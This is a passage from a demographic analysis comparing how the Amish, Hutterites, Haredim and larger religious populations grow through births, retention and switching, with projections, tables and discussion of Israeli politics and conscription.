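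Departures may thus have made the Amish somewhat more inclined to stay, but they cannot explain most of the rise in retention. The directories could provide a direct test. If parents pass this disposition on to their children, Amish parents whose siblings left should see more of their own children leave.

### The Hutterite decline

In the mid-twentieth century, the Hutterites looked even more likely than the Amish to keep growing. These communal Anabaptists live in colonies on the northern plains, mostly in Canada. According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, women averaged more than 10 births until about mid-century, and the colonies kept 98% of their children into the 1970s. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* notes that demographers treated them as the standard example of a population that does not limit births.

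Hutterite fertility began to fall in the 1960s and had reached 4.8 births per woman by 1990. Researchers point to later marriage as a cause. Steven Nolt of the Young Center adds that colonies follow a fairly standard building plan, so a couple can't add a room as an Amish family would. Retention has also fallen, to roughly the level of the Amish.

A 2024 directory lists 58,392 Hutterites in 544 colonies. The number of colonies had grown by only 12.6% since 2009, and based on its likely size in 2009, the population had grown by 0.4% to 1.4% a year. With 4.8 births per woman and 85% retention, it would grow by more than 2% a year, so fertility or retention has probably fallen further since 1990.

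Hutterite family size halved within about a generation, even though the Hutterites kept their faith and communal life and their religion still opposed birth control. Decades of selection favouring large families did not prevent the decline.

### When would the Amish be a majority?

There are about 800 other Americans for every Amish person. If the Amish keep growing by 3.1% a year and everyone else by 0.5%, then by the odds rule the Amish will be half of the US population in roughly 260 years. Reaching half would take about 215 years if the rest of the population stopped growing, or about 335 if the Amish grew at last year's 2.5% and everyone else still grew by 0.5%. These estimates count Canada's Amish as Americans, which makes little difference. *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (Young Center, 2026) lists 3,285 congregations in the two countries, of which only 56 are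 in Canada.

By the end of those 260 years, the country would have about 1.2 billion Amish and about as many other people. At the current average of about five people per household, the Amish would need 500 million to 900 million acres just to graze their horses, even if they all worked for wages instead of farming. Giving every Amish household a 40-acre farm would take about four times the land area of the United States.

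Land already affects where the Amish population grows. Donnermeyer found that settlements founded since 2000 were doubling in about 8 years, partly because families were moving in, while those founded before 1980 took 35 years. In 2012 he predicted that Holmes County, then 42% Amish, might have an Amish majority within 15 years, according to the website Peaceful Societies. Local majorities like this can arrive centuries before a national one, but they also lead young families to look for land elsewhere.

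An Amish majority would also have fewer outsiders to depend on. Amish businesses sell to non-Amish customers, and Amish patients use modern medicine, which a population that leaves school at 14 could not staff.

The calculation is very sensitive to family size. If Amish women's family size fell to an average of four children, with retention still at 85%, the Amish would take about 600 years to become a majority instead of 260. Hutterite family size fell by more than that in a few decades.

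Finally, the Amish would have to remain a single group. Donnermeyer expects slightly over a million Amish by mid-century if no schism turns some of them into a different denomination, and Shetler and Anderson attach a similar condition. The Amish broke away from the Swiss Mennonites in the 1690s and split many times themselves in the twentieth century.

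## The Haredim in Israel

The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, have about as many children as the Amish, and a similar share of those children stay in the community. But the Haredim already make up at least one in eight Israelis, and many of their families depend on state support, which the Amish largely do without. Haredim accept the authority of their rabbis, live and go to school mostly apart from other Israelis, and regard full-time study of the Torah as the highest calling for a man.

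### Two counts

Two research institutes disagree about how many Haredim there are. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach 2025) gives a higher count than the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy's *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky 2025).

| | Israel Democracy Institute | Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy |
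|---|---|---|
| Haredim in 2025 | 1.45 million | 1.31 million |
| Share of Israelis | 14.3% | 12.9% |
| Children per woman | 6.5 (2021–2023) | 6.2 (2023) |
| Growth per year | 4.2% | 3.45% |

Regev and Miletzky use government records linked by Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, including the population register and tax and education records. They use an algorithm to infer who is Haredi from clues such as where people live and which of several thousand religious schools they attended. Cahaner and Malach rely heavily on the bureau's figures but don't explain in their summary how they decide who counts as Haredi. In the bureau's Social Survey, people describe their own religiosity, according to Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious*.

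The definition of Haredi can matter a great deal. Cahaner and Malach say that most of the recruits whom official figures class as Haredi no longer consider themselves ultra-Orthodox. But a narrower definition probably doesn't fully explain why one institute counts fewer Haredim than the other. It should exclude people on the margins, who tend to have fewer children, and so raise the average family size, yet the institute with the lower count reports smaller families.

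Both institutes have a stake in the argument. Eli Paley, president of the Paley Foundation, founded the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy. In the preface to its report, he objects to the use of data to portray Haredim as a threat to Israel's future. The Israel Democracy Institute is a think tank that wants the state to make its support for Haredim conditional on army service, core school subjects and work. A low count helps Paley's case and a high one helps the think tank's, but having a stake doesn't show that either institute's count is wrong.

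### Why the projections differ

The two institutes differ much more about the future. The Central Bureau of Statistics projects that Haredim will be 24.4% of Israelis by 2050 and 32% by 2065. The Israel Democracy Institute, in *Haredim in Israel 2050*, uses newer administrative data and expects 22% by 2050. Regev and Miletzky expect only 18% to 23% by 2065.

| Projection for 2065 | Haredim | Share of Israelis |
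|---|---|---|
| Central Bureau of Statistics | 6.45 million | 32% |
| Regev and Miletzky, 6.2 children per woman | 5.13 million | 23% |
| Regev and Miletzky, 5.8 children | 4.65 million | 21% |
| Regev and Miletzky, 5.4 children | 4.07 million | 19% |
| Regev and Miletzky, 5 children | 3.82 million | 18% |

Even if fertility stays at 6.2, Regev and Miletzky expect 1.3 million fewer Haredim than the bureau does. About half of this difference comes from their lower starting count and half from slower growth. The bureau's figures imply that the Haredi population will grow by an average of 3.8% a year. Regev and Miletzky estimate natural increase at 3.85% a year, but subtracting net exits lowers their growth rate to 3.45%. They assume that 13.5% of young Haredim leave and that 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews join. Without net exits, their starting count would grow to about 5.9 million by 2065.

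The effect is about as large as the retained growth factor predicts. Losing 13.5% of each generation lowers growth by about half a percentage point a year if generations last 30 years, and the people who join offset some of this loss. Fertility makes a bigger difference within the range that Regev and Miletzky consider. If women average 5 children instead of 6.2, growth falls by another 0.7 percentage points a year.

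But different assumptions about Haredi births and exits explain only about half of the gap between 32% and 23%. The rest comes from different assumptions about other Israelis. The bureau expects there to be about 13.5 million of them in 2065, while Regev and Miletzky's shares imply about 17 million. Combining Regev and Miletzky's 5.13 million Haredim with the bureau's 13.5 million others would give a Haredi share of 27.5%.

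Regev and Miletzky project so many other Israelis because they assume that non-Haredi Jews will keep growing by 1.49% a year and Arabs by 2.34% for forty years. They note that growth among non-Haredi Jews has not slowed in three decades. But women in these groups average 2.3 and 2.6 children respectively, which without immigration would eventually sustain growth of only about 0.3% and 0.7% a year. Young populations can grow faster than that for a while because many of their members are at or approaching childbearing age, but the effect fades. Haredi growth would slow less, since 6.2 children per woman and 86.5% retention would sustain about 3.1% a year. A Haredi share in the mid-to-high twenties by 2065 therefore looks more likely than either 18% or 32%, if Haredi women keep having about six children.

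The differences compound over time. By the odds rule, Haredim would become half of the population in about 70 years at the bureau's average growth rates, and in about 110 years under Regev and Miletzky's highest scenario.

### Who leaves

Out for Change, an organisation that helps people who leave the Haredi community, has measured how many do. Its main source was the Social Survey, which in some years has also asked people how religious their home was when they were 15. Tercatin reports the share of people from Haredi homes who no longer identify as Haredi:

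| Year of birth | Share who have left |
|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | about 13% |
| 1960s to 1981 | about 7.5% |
| 1982–1986 | 8.9% |
| 1987–1991 | 10.3% |
| 1992–1996 | 11.3% |
| 1997–2001 | 12.5% |

Most people who leave do so by age 25, so the figure for the youngest group may still rise a little. It is already close to the 13.5% that Regev and Miletzky assume.

The rate of departure fell at first and then rose for decades. If departures were selecting for loyalty, it should have kept falling. Adar Anisman, head of research at Out for Change, attributes the early fall to the community, which was fairly open in Israel's first decades and began closing itself off in the 1970s. How easy it is to leave seems to matter more here than any inherited disposition to stay.

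The survey probably misses some departures. Yehuda Moses left the Belz Hasidic community with five children. Any of them who were under 15 when the household stopped being Haredi would not count as having grown up Haredi.

Leaving the Haredim seldom means giving up religion. Among former Haredim, 46% call themselves religious and another 20% traditional-religious, while 18% are secular. If the youngest group follows this pattern, about 2 in 100 people from Haredi homes become secular. Departures therefore slow the spread of the Haredi way of life much more than the spread of Jewish observance. They also change attitudes to the army, since 58% of those who leave enlist or do national civilian service, while the vast majority of Haredim do neither.

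Leaving Haredi society is financially hard, especially for men. Only 16% of Haredi boys take any of the school-leaving exams that universities require, compared with 86% of pupils in the state and state-religious systems. Out for Change found that 58% of former Haredi men work in low-skilled jobs, compared with 33% of current Haredi men. Many who leave also lose their parents' financial help, although only 10% of the former Haredim the organisation surveyed had no contact with their parents.

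### Fertility in the three main streams

Haredi society has three main streams, whose family sizes differ considerably. Hasidim and Litvaks both have traditions from Eastern Europe. Hasidim belong to communities that each follow a hereditary or chosen leader called a rebbe, while Litvaks put more emphasis on scholarship. Sephardic Haredim have roots in North Africa and the Middle East. Regev and Miletzky count Chabad separately, although it is a Hasidic movement. It has about 52,000 members in Israel.

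| Stream | Haredim in 2025 | Children per woman, 1955 | Early-2000s peak | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasidic | 384,000 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Litvak | 450,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Sephardic | 424,000 | about 7 | 6.9 | 5.3 |

If the same share of children stayed in each of the three streams, the ratio of Hasidim to Sephardic Haredim would double in about 75 years. Selection would then be changing which kind of Haredi life is most common, as it may be changing the balance between stricter and more lenient Amish.

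These figures have changed in the past, so none of them should be treated as permanent. Litvak fertility doubled in 45 years, far too quickly for selection to be the main cause. Regev and Miletzky connect the rise to the "society of learners", the ideal that men should study full-time, and to the growing prestige of large families. Sephardic fertility fell to 4.9 children per woman in the 1970s, rose by two as Sephardic Haredim adopted this model, and then fell again.

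Fertility has changed just as fast within some cities. In Elad, a Haredi city with many Sephardic residents, it fell from 8.5 children per woman in 2002 to 5.2 in 2023. In Bnei Brak, one of the two largest Haredi centres, fertility fell only from 6.7 to 6.3. Haredi women in Tel Aviv average 3.4.

### From births to votes

Two parties represent most Haredi voters. United Torah Judaism gets its votes almost entirely from Haredim of European origin, while Shas has appealed to Sephardic Jews more broadly. Cahaner and Malach report that the parties' combined share of the vote rose from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022.

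Births alone can't account for that rise. More than half of Haredim are under 19, so their share of voters is well below their share of the population. Shas made up some of the difference by attracting Sephardic voters who weren't Haredi, but many of them left in the election of 27 October 2026. Drukman (2026), in *How Netanyahu's bloc gained 83,000 votes but lost 11 Knesset seats*, calculates that Shas lost about 95,000 votes. Its share of the vote fell from 8.25% to 5.26%, and its seats in parliament from 11 to 6. Its support in working-class Sephardic communities dropped by 37%, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli ultra-Orthodox party thuds from kingmakers to election losers* (2026).

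Shas officials attribute one of the party's worst-ever defeats to its position on military service. Its spiritual leader, Rabbi Yitzhak Yosef, had told Haredi men to refuse the draft even if they weren't studying Torah. The Jerusalem Post notes in *Shas officials blame draft stance for one of party's worst-ever defeats* that a party whose voters have so many children could have expected to grow to 12 or 13 seats. Shas had relied on persuading voters as well as on births, and in one election it lost more votes than years of births could replace.

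United Torah Judaism, which depends much more on births, did better. It gained about 40,000 votes, according to Israel National News' *Small parties waste nearly 200,000 votes* (2026). That is an increase of about 14% in four years, roughly what a population growing by 3.5% a year would add. Higher turnout may explain part of it. The party still has only seven seats because turnout rose even more among other Israelis. The two parties' combined share of the vote fell to about 11%.

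Dissent within the community drew few votes. *Shas and United Torah Judaism fear further losses* (Freid, 2026) gives a partial count in which a new party for working Haredim and those open to army service had about 9,000 votes. A party representing draft evaders had slightly more.

### The conscription dispute

Military service is compulsory for most Jewish Israelis, but Haredi men have long avoided it by studying in religious academies called yeshivas. In 2024, only 2,560 men classed as Haredi entered the army. The Israel Democracy Institute estimates that Haredim are 23.5% of young people of draft age, and that their share will reach 40% by 2050 on the official projection. If Haredi men still don't enlist by then, only 45% of Israel's 18-year-old men will serve.

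The war that began in October 2023 made the exemption much harder to defend politically. In July 2026, parliament passed a law protecting Haredi draft evaders from arrest. The High Court suspended it less than a day later (Bandel and Freid, 2026, *High Court freezes law shielding ultra-Orthodox draft dodgers from arrest*). In September, a panel of nine judges unanimously struck it down, and eight of them held that it was unconstitutional (Baruch, 2026, *Supreme Court unanimously strikes down law freezing arrests of haredi draft evaders*).

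The October election then gave the Haredi parties a new opportunity, despite their losses. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats, the opposition bloc 48 and the Arab parties 19, according to Globes' *Count complete* (2026). The opposition, led by Gadi Eisenkot, had promised to enforce conscription, but it now needed partners, and several of its leaders objected to relying on the Arab parties.

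By the end of November, Eisenkot had agreed to freeze arrests and exempt men aged 26 and over, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot, UTJ make progress in coalition talks despite deadlock over conscription law* (2026). On 3 December, negotiators agreed on a wider exemption for Torah students, but reports of its terms conflict. The Jerusalem Post's *Yashar, UTJ near coalition agreement as Naftali Bennett abandoned by B'Yachad* cites a Haredi outlet that says the deal has no enlistment quotas or penalties for yeshiva students, while i24NEWS's *Eisenkot agrees with UTJ on Torah study law, 50% Haredi draft target* (2026) reports a target of drafting half of Haredi men. Eisenkot also offered UTJ the power to block legislation and the state budget, according to Israel National News' *Eisenkot's sweeping offer to the haredim* (2026).

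*Haredi party pulls back from supporting Eisenkot* (Baruch, 2026) reports that on 7 December United Torah Judaism's rabbis had still not decided whether to accept the offer, although Eisenkot had announced that he had formed a government. Whatever they decide, seven seats were enough to make a bloc that had campaigned for conscription offer an exemption from it. A Haredi party's bargaining power depends both on how many Haredim there are and on how evenly the other parties are divided.

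### Can growth outlast the subsidies?

The ideal of full-time study is expensive. 54% of Haredi men have jobs, more than 30 percentage points below other Jewish men, and wives often support the family. Cahaner and Malach report that 33% of Haredi families are poor, compared with 14% of other Jewish families. Haredi households pay a third as much income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. The state also funds Haredi schools and yeshivas, sometimes through coalition deals. *High Court freezes millions in coalition funds for ultra-Orthodox institutions, settlements* (Bandel, 2026) reports that the court froze some of this money in August 2026 over apparent procedural flaws. The court later released 286 million shekels for Haredi education, according to The Yeshiva World's *High Court Releases NIS 286 Million In Frozen Funding For Chareidi Education*.

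Haredi growth makes these subsidies harder to afford. The Israel Democracy Institute calculates that if education and work patterns stay as they are, the average household's net payment to the state will be 1,000 shekels a month lower by 2050, a loss equal to about a quarter of the taxes households pay today. It also estimates that GDP will be about 10% lower than if Haredim studied and worked like other Jews. Both estimates use the bureau's high population projection, so they may be too pessimistic, but a smaller Haredi share would only delay the problem. Growth also gives the Haredi parties more voters, which helps them defend the subsidies. It is hard to know whether the financial strain or the added votes will have the stronger effect.

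Israel's cuts to child allowances in the early 2000s give some idea of what happens when support shrinks. Haredi fertility peaked at 7.3 children per woman in 2003 and fell to 6.2 by 2020, while the share of Haredi men with jobs rose from about a third in 2002 to just over half by 2015. Regev and Miletzky think the cuts may have contributed to the fall in fertility, along with housing costs and women's move into more demanding jobs. Even if the cuts caused the entire decline, they lowered fertility by about one child per woman, and the Haredi population kept growing rapidly.

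Men's choices between work and study appear more sensitive to money. Their employment stopped rising after about 2015, and the number of men in yeshivas and kollels (academies for married men) grew by 83% between 2013 and 2023. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably explains the shift. Men who study are also exempt from the draft, which gives them another reason not to take a job.

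Deep cuts would therefore probably threaten the society of learners before they threatened Haredi growth. The Amish average six children without such support, but their men start work at 14. Many Haredi men have little secular education and would have to find work in expensive cities. Some Haredim are already adjusting. The share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married has fallen from 46% in 2014 to about 35%. State-run Haredi schools, which get steadier public funding and offer families relief from high tuition fees, now teach 7.8% of Haredi primary pupils, up from 0.6% in 2014.

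More work and schooling could also make it easier to leave the community, and Haredi leaders oppose the draft partly because they believe army service makes men secular. But only a very large change would stop the growth. If fertility fell to 4.8 children per woman, its level in 1955, and the share of children who leave doubled to 27%, the Haredim would still grow by about 1.7% a year, assuming 30-year generations and no converts. At today's rate of leaving, they would stop growing only if women averaged about 2.4 children, one fewer than Haredi women have even in Tel Aviv.

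A fall of that size has already happened among Arab women in Israel, who had more children than Haredi women for most of the 1970s. Their average fell from 6.2 children in 1973 to 2.6 in 2022, as they gained education and more of them took jobs. Haredi women are now going through some of the same changes. Four-fifths of them work, and almost a fifth of those in their early thirties have a degree.

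## Births against switching in large religious populations

The Amish and the Haredim keep about 85% of their children and attract few outsiders, so births largely decide how fast they grow. Far more people enter and leave the large religions, so a birth advantage may not be enough to make them grow.

Demographers separate these causes by writing the change in a group's size as a sum:

change = (births − deaths) + (immigrants − emigrants) + (people who join − people who leave)

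The first bracket is natural increase, which depends on a group's age as well as its family size. Migration doesn't change a group's worldwide total, but it can greatly change the group's size in one region. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* estimates that Europe's Muslim population grew by 6.2 million over the decade, including about 3.5 million people born outside Europe.

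Researchers have to estimate much of how births and switching change the size of religious groups. They usually assign newborns their mother's religion. Pew found no worldwide data on how life expectancy differs by religion within a country, so it assumed every group had the national life expectancy.

### American Protestants

In 1973, 57% of American Protestants aged 25 to 74 belonged to "mainline" churches, such as the Methodists, Presbyterians and Episcopalians. By 1998, 47% did, and most belonged to conservative churches, such as the Southern Baptists and Pentecostals. The usual explanation is that people converted from mainline to stricter churches. Hout, Greeley and Wilde tested this in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (2001), using the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since 1974 which denomination they grew up in.

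Hout and colleagues compared people by year of birth, from 1903 to 1973. For each birth year, their model starts with the parents' generation and uses the number of children per woman, and the ages at which women had them, to calculate how many people grew up in each type of church. It then adds the people who joined as adults and subtracts those who left. With every input at its observed value, the model predicted that the mainline share would fall by 23 percentage points, and the actual fall was 22. The researchers then reran the model with some of the causes removed.

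| What differs or changes in the model | Predicted fall in mainline share | Predicted fall as a percentage of actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 23 points | 105% |
| Births only | 17 points | 76% |
| Mainline-to-conservative switching only | 1 point | 4% |
| Conservative-to-mainline switching only | 8 points | 36% |
| All joining and leaving, but not births | 10 points | 43% |

Among women born early in the twentieth century, those in conservative churches had about one more child than mainline women, and they had their children earlier. The gap had narrowed to 0.15 children for women born in 1951. The share of people raised mainline who switched to a conservative church stayed at about 13% throughout the period. The share of people raised conservative who moved to a mainline church fell from 21% to 9%, largely because upwardly mobile conservatives stopped changing churches.

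The percentages add up to more than 100 because the causes overlap, so the 76% for births isn't a share of a fixed total. *Birth dearth*, a popular article by the same three sociologists in The Christian Century, attributes 70% of the shift to fertility and 30% to the drop in conservative-to-mainline switching, but doesn't explain why these figures differ. In the original paper, leaving out people aged 25 to 34 would raise the figure for births to 93%. The model also requires birth rates for women born before 1900. The survey included few of these women, so Hout and colleagues estimated their birth rates by assuming that the gap had grown steadily from zero in 1850. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but births are the largest cause in every version.

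However, the calculation shows only that births decided which Protestants gained on the others. Protestants as a whole fell from 63% of American adults in the early 1970s to 54% in the late 1990s, and a growing number of people were leaving Protestantism altogether. Among people raised mainline, the share who ended up with no religion rose from 3% of those born in 1900–1909 to 12% of those born in 1960–1973.

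### Christians, Muslims and the unaffiliated

Pew's study of 2010–2020 covers 201 countries and territories and includes people who leave religion. It calls people with no religion "unaffiliated".

| Group | Children per woman, 2010–2015 | Net gain or loss from switching, per 100 raised in the group | Change in numbers, 2010–2020 | Share of world population, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 2.7 | −11.6 | +122 million | 28.8% |
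| Muslims | 3.1 | about 0 | +347 million | 25.6% |
| Unaffiliated | 1.7 | +16.7 | +270 million | 24.2% |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | −9.8 | −19 million | 4.1% |

For every 100 people raised Christian, 17.1 had left Christianity and 5.5 others had joined. Most of those who left now have no religion. As a result, the Christian share of the world's population fell by 1.8 percentage points even though Christians had larger families, while the unaffiliated share rose by almost one point.

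The Muslim share rose by 1.8 percentage points, and switching contributed almost nothing to the increase. About one in 100 people raised Muslim had left the religion, and a similar number had joined. Muslims had the largest families of any group and were also the youngest, with 35% under 15 in 2010, compared with 19% of the unaffiliated.

The result for Christians is less secure than it looks, because they would outgrow the unaffiliated if these averages held for a whole generation. A Christian woman's 2.7 children would become 2.4 Christian adults after a net loss of 11.6% from switching, while an unaffiliated woman's 1.7 children would become 2.0 unaffiliated adults after a net gain of 16.7%. Higher child mortality in poorer Christian countries would narrow this gap but probably not close it.

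Yet the unaffiliated grew by about 17% over the decade and Christians by only 6%. One reason is that low fertility takes a long time to shrink a population. In China, where two-thirds of the unaffiliated live, fertility fell below replacement level in the early 1990s, but the population did not begin to shrink until three decades later. Another possible reason is that people left Christianity faster during the decade than these averages suggest. The unaffiliated could therefore lose ground as their populations age, unless more people leave Christianity in sub-Saharan Africa, where 31% of Christians now live and birth rates are high.

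### What the switching data leave out

Pew calculates switching rates from what adults under 55 report about their childhood and current religion. The answers don't include when people switched, so someone who left a church in 1990 counts the same as someone who left in 2015.

Switching rates also leave out losses that happen without anyone switching. Parents who still call themselves Christian may raise their children with no religion, and those children will later report, correctly, that they never left one. Pew Research Center notes that hardly any international data exist on how often this happens. Switching rates alone could therefore seriously understate how often parents fail to pass their religion on to their children.

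Pew Research Center had no data on switching for 84 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, which together hold 8% of the world's population, and assumed that nobody there switched. Data are also doubtful where leaving Islam is dangerous. Iran's census records more than 99% of people as Muslim, but anonymous online surveys find that a considerable share don't identify as Muslim. Pew warns that such surveys can mislead because they don't draw random samples. Still, the true rate of leaving Islam could be well above one in 100.

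In China, Pew counts people as religious only if they claim a formal religious identity. By that measure 90% of the population is unaffiliated, though many of them may still visit temples or honour gods. Pew used the same measure for 2010 and 2020, so the choice of measure affects the size of the unaffiliated group much more than its growth.

Pew's worldwide figures also don't count moves within a religion, which can be large. Deseret News (2026) reports that in Brazil, 15% of people raised outside Protestantism have become Protestant, many of them former Catholics, while 6% have left it. A Catholic who becomes a Pentecostal may well take on new views about family life. Pew's worldwide figures would not show any of the shift that Hout and colleagues studied.

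### Larger families in shrinking churches

Finland records every resident's religious membership each year, which provides better data than a survey can. Kolk and Saarela (2024), in *Religion and Fertility*, followed nearly 1.3 million people born between 1956 and 1975 who lived in the country from age 15 to 45. Women who belonged to the Lutheran state church at 45 had 2.00 children on average, compared with 1.63 for women with no religion. The averages for men were 1.77 and 1.55.

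Part of this gap comes from who leaves. Women who gave up their religion had about 0.2 fewer children than women who stayed in the state church throughout. When Kolk and Saarela allowed for education, place of residence, marriage and changes of religion, the gap between church members and women with no religion shrank by about half. Strictness alone doesn't produce large families. Finnish Mormon women averaged 2.77 children, but Jehovah's Witness women averaged 1.56, fewer than women with no religion.

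Despite these differences, the share of Finns with a religious affiliation fell from more than 90% in the early 1970s to 70% by 2020.

In some countries, the gap in births between practising and less religious women has widened as church attendance has fallen. Peri-Rotem (2016), in *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe*, compared women who attend services at least monthly with those who attend less often or have no religion. Among French women born in the early 1960s, the youngest group with nearly complete families, practising Catholics had 2.6 children on average, Catholics who rarely attended had 1.9, and women with no religion had 1.7. Among practising members of the Dutch Reformed Church, the average rose from 2.4 to 3.0 across the birth cohorts. In Britain, however, the gap narrowed.

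Over the same period, regular church attendance fell from almost 40% of Dutch people born in the 1930s to 13% of those born in the 1970s. As a church shrinks, a larger share of its members tends to take its teaching on family life seriously, so average family size in the church can rise without any member having more children. A widening gap in family size between churchgoers and others is therefore weak evidence that religion is recovering.

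### The gap in the United States

The gap Pew found between middle-aged Christians (2.2 children) and people with no religion (1.8) looks much larger among younger women. *America's Growing Religious-Secular Fertility Divide* puts total fertility in 2020–2022 at about 2.1 for women who attended services weekly and 1.3 for women who never did. Lyman Stone wrote the brief for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that encourages marriage and childbearing.

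Pew counts the children people have had, whereas Stone's figures reflect current birth rates. The eventual gap could be smaller than his figures imply if some younger women without a religion have children later or return to church when they become mothers.

Stone expects births to be too few to offset American religions' losses from switching. He estimates from Pew's 2014 survey that these religions lose a net 16% of people per generation this way. Religious women would need about 2.44 children each to make up for the loss, but they have 1.8 or 1.9 when occasional attenders are included. Stone forecasts that religious communities will shrink by about 25% per generation without immigration. The share of women aged 18 to 44 who attend weekly fell from about 35% in 2002 to 24% in 2019.

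Family size also differs by political outlook. The Institute for Family Studies report *The Growing Link Between Marriage, Fertility, and Partisanship* found that among women born in 1975–1979, conservatives have had an average of 2.1 children, moderates 1.8 and liberals 1.5. Conservative women are more likely to marry and want more children.

The gap in family size between left- and right-leaning Americans is fairly new. *Left-leaning Americans are driving the U.S. birth decline, new study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the evolutionary researchers Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber found almost no link between politics and family size among Americans born in the early 1900s. A large gap opened among those born in 1943–1947. Fieder connects it to modern contraception, though the data can't be used to test this. White Americans account for most of the gap, and the researchers found no similar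 one among Black Americans.

*The Ideological Fertility Divide* (Flynn, Harold and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 7,000 Americans aged 18 to 54. Conservatives had 1.40 children on average and liberals 1.09, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, religion, marriage, income and education. About 18% of liberals doubted that they would be good parents, twice the share among conservatives. Flynn and colleagues caution that having children may itself build confidence in one's parenting, and that people with few children may be more likely to become liberal.

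Fieder suggests that differences in birth rates explain much of the recent shift to the right in many countries. This is hard to believe, because birth rates change a population's politics slowly when many children disagree with their parents. Suppose that conservatives and liberals start out equal in number, that conservatives average 2.1 children and liberals 1.5, and that 70% of children share their parents' politics while the rest switch sides. After a generation, conservatives would make up 53% of the two groups. A shift of three points in about 28 years could matter in close elections, but it can't explain a swing over a few years.

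### Testing old forecasts

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that births would eventually stop secularisation. He expected moderate believers to keep drifting away from religion, which would leave secular people, who have few children, and committed believers, who have many. He also expected religious immigrants to add to the number of believers.

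In *Secularism, Fundamentalism, or Catholicism?*, Skirbekk, Kaufmann and Goujon (2010) projected that Protestants would fall from 47% of the US population in 2003 to 39% in 2043, while Hispanic Catholics would rise from 10% to 18%. They expected the nonreligious share to peak before 2043.

Protestantism declined much faster than projected. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 40% of adults were Protestant, according to The Week's *US Christianity's long decline has halted, Pew finds*, so the Protestant share had fallen in about 20 years by nearly as much as projected for 40. The two sources count people somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Catholics of all backgrounds made up 19% of adults, barely more than the share projected for Hispanic Catholics alone in 2043. In the United States, 8.4 people leave Catholicism for every person who joins, according to Pew Research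 Center's *Catholicism in U.S. loses more people than it gains from ‘religious switching’*.

The forecast of a peak may still prove right. The unaffiliated rose from 16% of American adults in 2007 to 29% in 2023–24, but by then their share had been fairly stable for about five years. Pew Research Center describes the Christian share as levelling off "at least temporarily".

Births can hardly be the main reason for this. With an average of 2.2 children per family, against 1.8 for the unaffiliated, Christians would gain less than one percentage point on the unaffiliated in five years. People must have been leaving Christianity more slowly, or something else, such as immigration, must have made up for the losses. This is also a reason to be cautious about Stone's forecast, which assumes people will keep switching at the earlier rate.

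Kaufmann, Goujon and Skirbekk (2012) argued in *The End of Secularization in Europe?* that religious decline had effectively stopped among people born after 1945 in six north-western countries. They thought western Europe might be more religious in 2100 than in 2000. Peri-Rotem's data give this some support, since attendance in Britain, France and the Netherlands was not much lower among people born in the 1970s than among those born in the 1960s.

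But religious identity has continued to decline. Pew Research Center estimates that by 2020 Christians had fallen to 49% of the population in the United Kingdom and 46% in France, and that 54% of Dutch people were religiously unaffiliated. Christianity Today (2025) reports that more than a third of Spanish adults are former Christians who now have no religion. The forecast for 2100 could still come true, but the early evidence is against a general recovery.

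Hout and colleagues also forecast that the mainline share of Protestants would stop falling among new cohorts, because the birth gap had nearly closed and conservative-to-mainline switching could not fall much further. Stone's later estimates suggest otherwise. He puts fertility at 1.5 or 1.6 in liberal Protestant denominations and about 1.8 in conservative ones. He expects the liberal denominations to shrink by 48% in a generation and the conservative ones by 26%. Stone classifies churches by their members' beliefs about the Bible, so the comparison with Hout and colleagues' forecast is rough.

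### When births win

The table uses the odds rule to compare these cases. It shows the yearly change in the odds of the group with larger families, first the change expected from births alone and then the actual change. The birth figures are approximate and assume 28-year generations.

| Groups | Births alone | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative against mainline Protestants, US, people born 1900–1975 | +0.8% | +1.1% |
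| Christians against unaffiliated, US, 2007 to 2023–24 | +0.7% | −5.0% |
| Affiliated against unaffiliated, Finland, early 1970s to 2020 | +0.7% | −2.8% |
| Christians against unaffiliated, world, 2010–2020 | +1.7% | −1.0% |

Conservative Protestants had about as large a birth advantage over mainline Protestants as American Christians had over the unaffiliated. The outcomes differed because Protestants moved between conservative and mainline churches in both directions, while far more people left Christianity than joined it.

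The settled-share formula for a group that loses some of its children can also be turned around to show how large a loss cancels a birth advantage. If religious women have F children and nonreligious women G, the religious share stays the same when

net loss per generation = (1 − G/F) × nonreligious share of the population

If religious people average 2.2 children and nonreligious people 1.8, the gap is about 18% of the religious figure. Multiplying that by the nonreligious share of the population gives the net loss to switching that would cancel the religious advantage in births. When only 5% of people are nonreligious, a loss of less than 1 in 100 is enough, because even a few people leaving a large majority add a lot to a small minority. When half the population is nonreligious, the loss must be about 9 in 100. Switching therefore has its greatest effect early in secularisation, and births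 matter more as the religious share falls.

How far that share falls depends heavily on the birth gap. At Stone's net loss of 16% per generation, religious Americans would eventually settle at about 12% of the population if religious women averaged 2.2 children and nonreligious women 1.8. If the averages were 1.85 and 1.3, as Stone's figures suggest, the religious share would settle at about 46%, although both groups would shrink without immigration.

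Births are most likely to outweigh switching in a small group with much larger families than its neighbours. A group that makes up 10% of the population and averages 2.6 children per woman, while everyone else averages 1.8, can lose 28% of its children each generation and still keep its share. In the Netherlands, conservative Protestants, whose practising members have about 2.6 children, stayed at about 10% of each birth cohort from the 1930s to the 1970s, while the Catholic and Dutch Reformed shares fell.

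## Historical cases of demographic competition

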